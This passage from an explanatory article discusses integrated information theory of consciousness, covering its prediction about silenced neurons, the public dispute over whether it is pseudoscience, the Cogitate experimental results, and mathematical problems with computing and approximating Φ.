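A recording of which units are on would be the same in the second and third cases, but in the third case E can no longer change state. Researchers could produce this difference in a brain by disabling already silent neurons with a drug or a light-controlled protein. Tononi and Koch predict that the person's experience would change. They also suggest that some meditators come close to a state in which they still have an experience while almost every neuron in the cortex is silent but able to fire.

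They compare a silent neuron to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes learned something from the dog's silence because it could have barked. Similarly, a neuron that could have fired but did not makes some past and future states of the brain more likely than others. A disabled neuron's silence does not have this effect.

The dog's silence mattered because Holmes noticed it. No one notices a silent neuron in the brain, so IIT's supporters must say that its unused capacity matters directly, as they do in the case of the device that erases what a network would have done under other inputs. This makes their prediction hard to test. If the disabled neurons would have stayed silent anyway, disabling them changes neither what the other neurons do nor what the person says. Asking the person about the missing part of the experience might help, but only if the question would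 normally have made those neurons fire, and then the two cases would also differ in activity.

### Is IIT a scientific theory?

Disputes like these became public in September 2023, when more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. In March 2025 a large group of critics, writing as IIT-Concerned, repeated the charge in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* They argued that no experiment could test the theory's central claims, and objected to its implication that very simple systems have experience. Tononi and colleagues replied that their critics assumed consciousness is a kind of computation, and so left out experience itself. Álex Gómez-Marín and Anil Seth criticised both sides for trying to disqualify each other and defended a science of consciousness that allows several approaches.

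The charge of pseudoscience is too sweeping if it covers everything IIT's supporters say. In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published results from experiments that supporters of IIT and workspace theory had helped design. IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw something, and the recordings did not show this. A theory that makes predictions that can fail is not pseudoscience. But the prediction depended on extra assumptions about where in the brain the main complex lies, so neither result could have tested IIT's claim that experience is identical to causal structure.

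*Integrated information theory*, whose contributors include Seth, is sympathetic to the theory but finds serious faults in its mathematics. Nobody has calculated Φ for a real physical system, partly because the number of possibilities grows so fast. Six units have 63 subsets, which could in principle overlap in about nine billion billion ways. Supporters often say they use approximations instead, but according to the paper that is the wrong word. An approximation has a limit on how far off it can be, and no one can give such a limit for the perturbational complexity index or any other measure of brain activity. These measures are stand-ins for Φ, as a country's economic output is for its standard of living. When researchers tried several stand-ins on the same simple models, some went up while others went down.

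Faster computers would not solve the deeper problem. The calculation starts from a table that gives the probability of each next state, given the present one. Many systems have no such table, because their next state also depends on earlier ones. A photograph of a child on a swing shows where the swing is but not which way it is moving, so you cannot use it to predict where the swing will be a moment later. Descriptions of the brain in terms of neurons usually leave out needed information in the same way. IIT requires researchers to compare every possible way of dividing a system into units and time steps, so the result is undefined if even one division lacks a table. The formulas also require separate units that change in steps, whereas the best theories in physics describe fields that vary continuously.

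The paper objects less to the claim that experience is everywhere. It interprets IIT as implying that complexes fill all of space without gaps, so that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one complex at any time, and nearly all complexes have almost no content. For readers who dislike this, it suggests calling these tiny cases "proto-consciousness" and keeping the word "consciousness" for structures above a certain level of complexity. This is harmless as a choice of words. But if the threshold is supposed to mark where feeling begins, someone would have to explain why it lies at that level, and IIT would have an arbitrary value after all.
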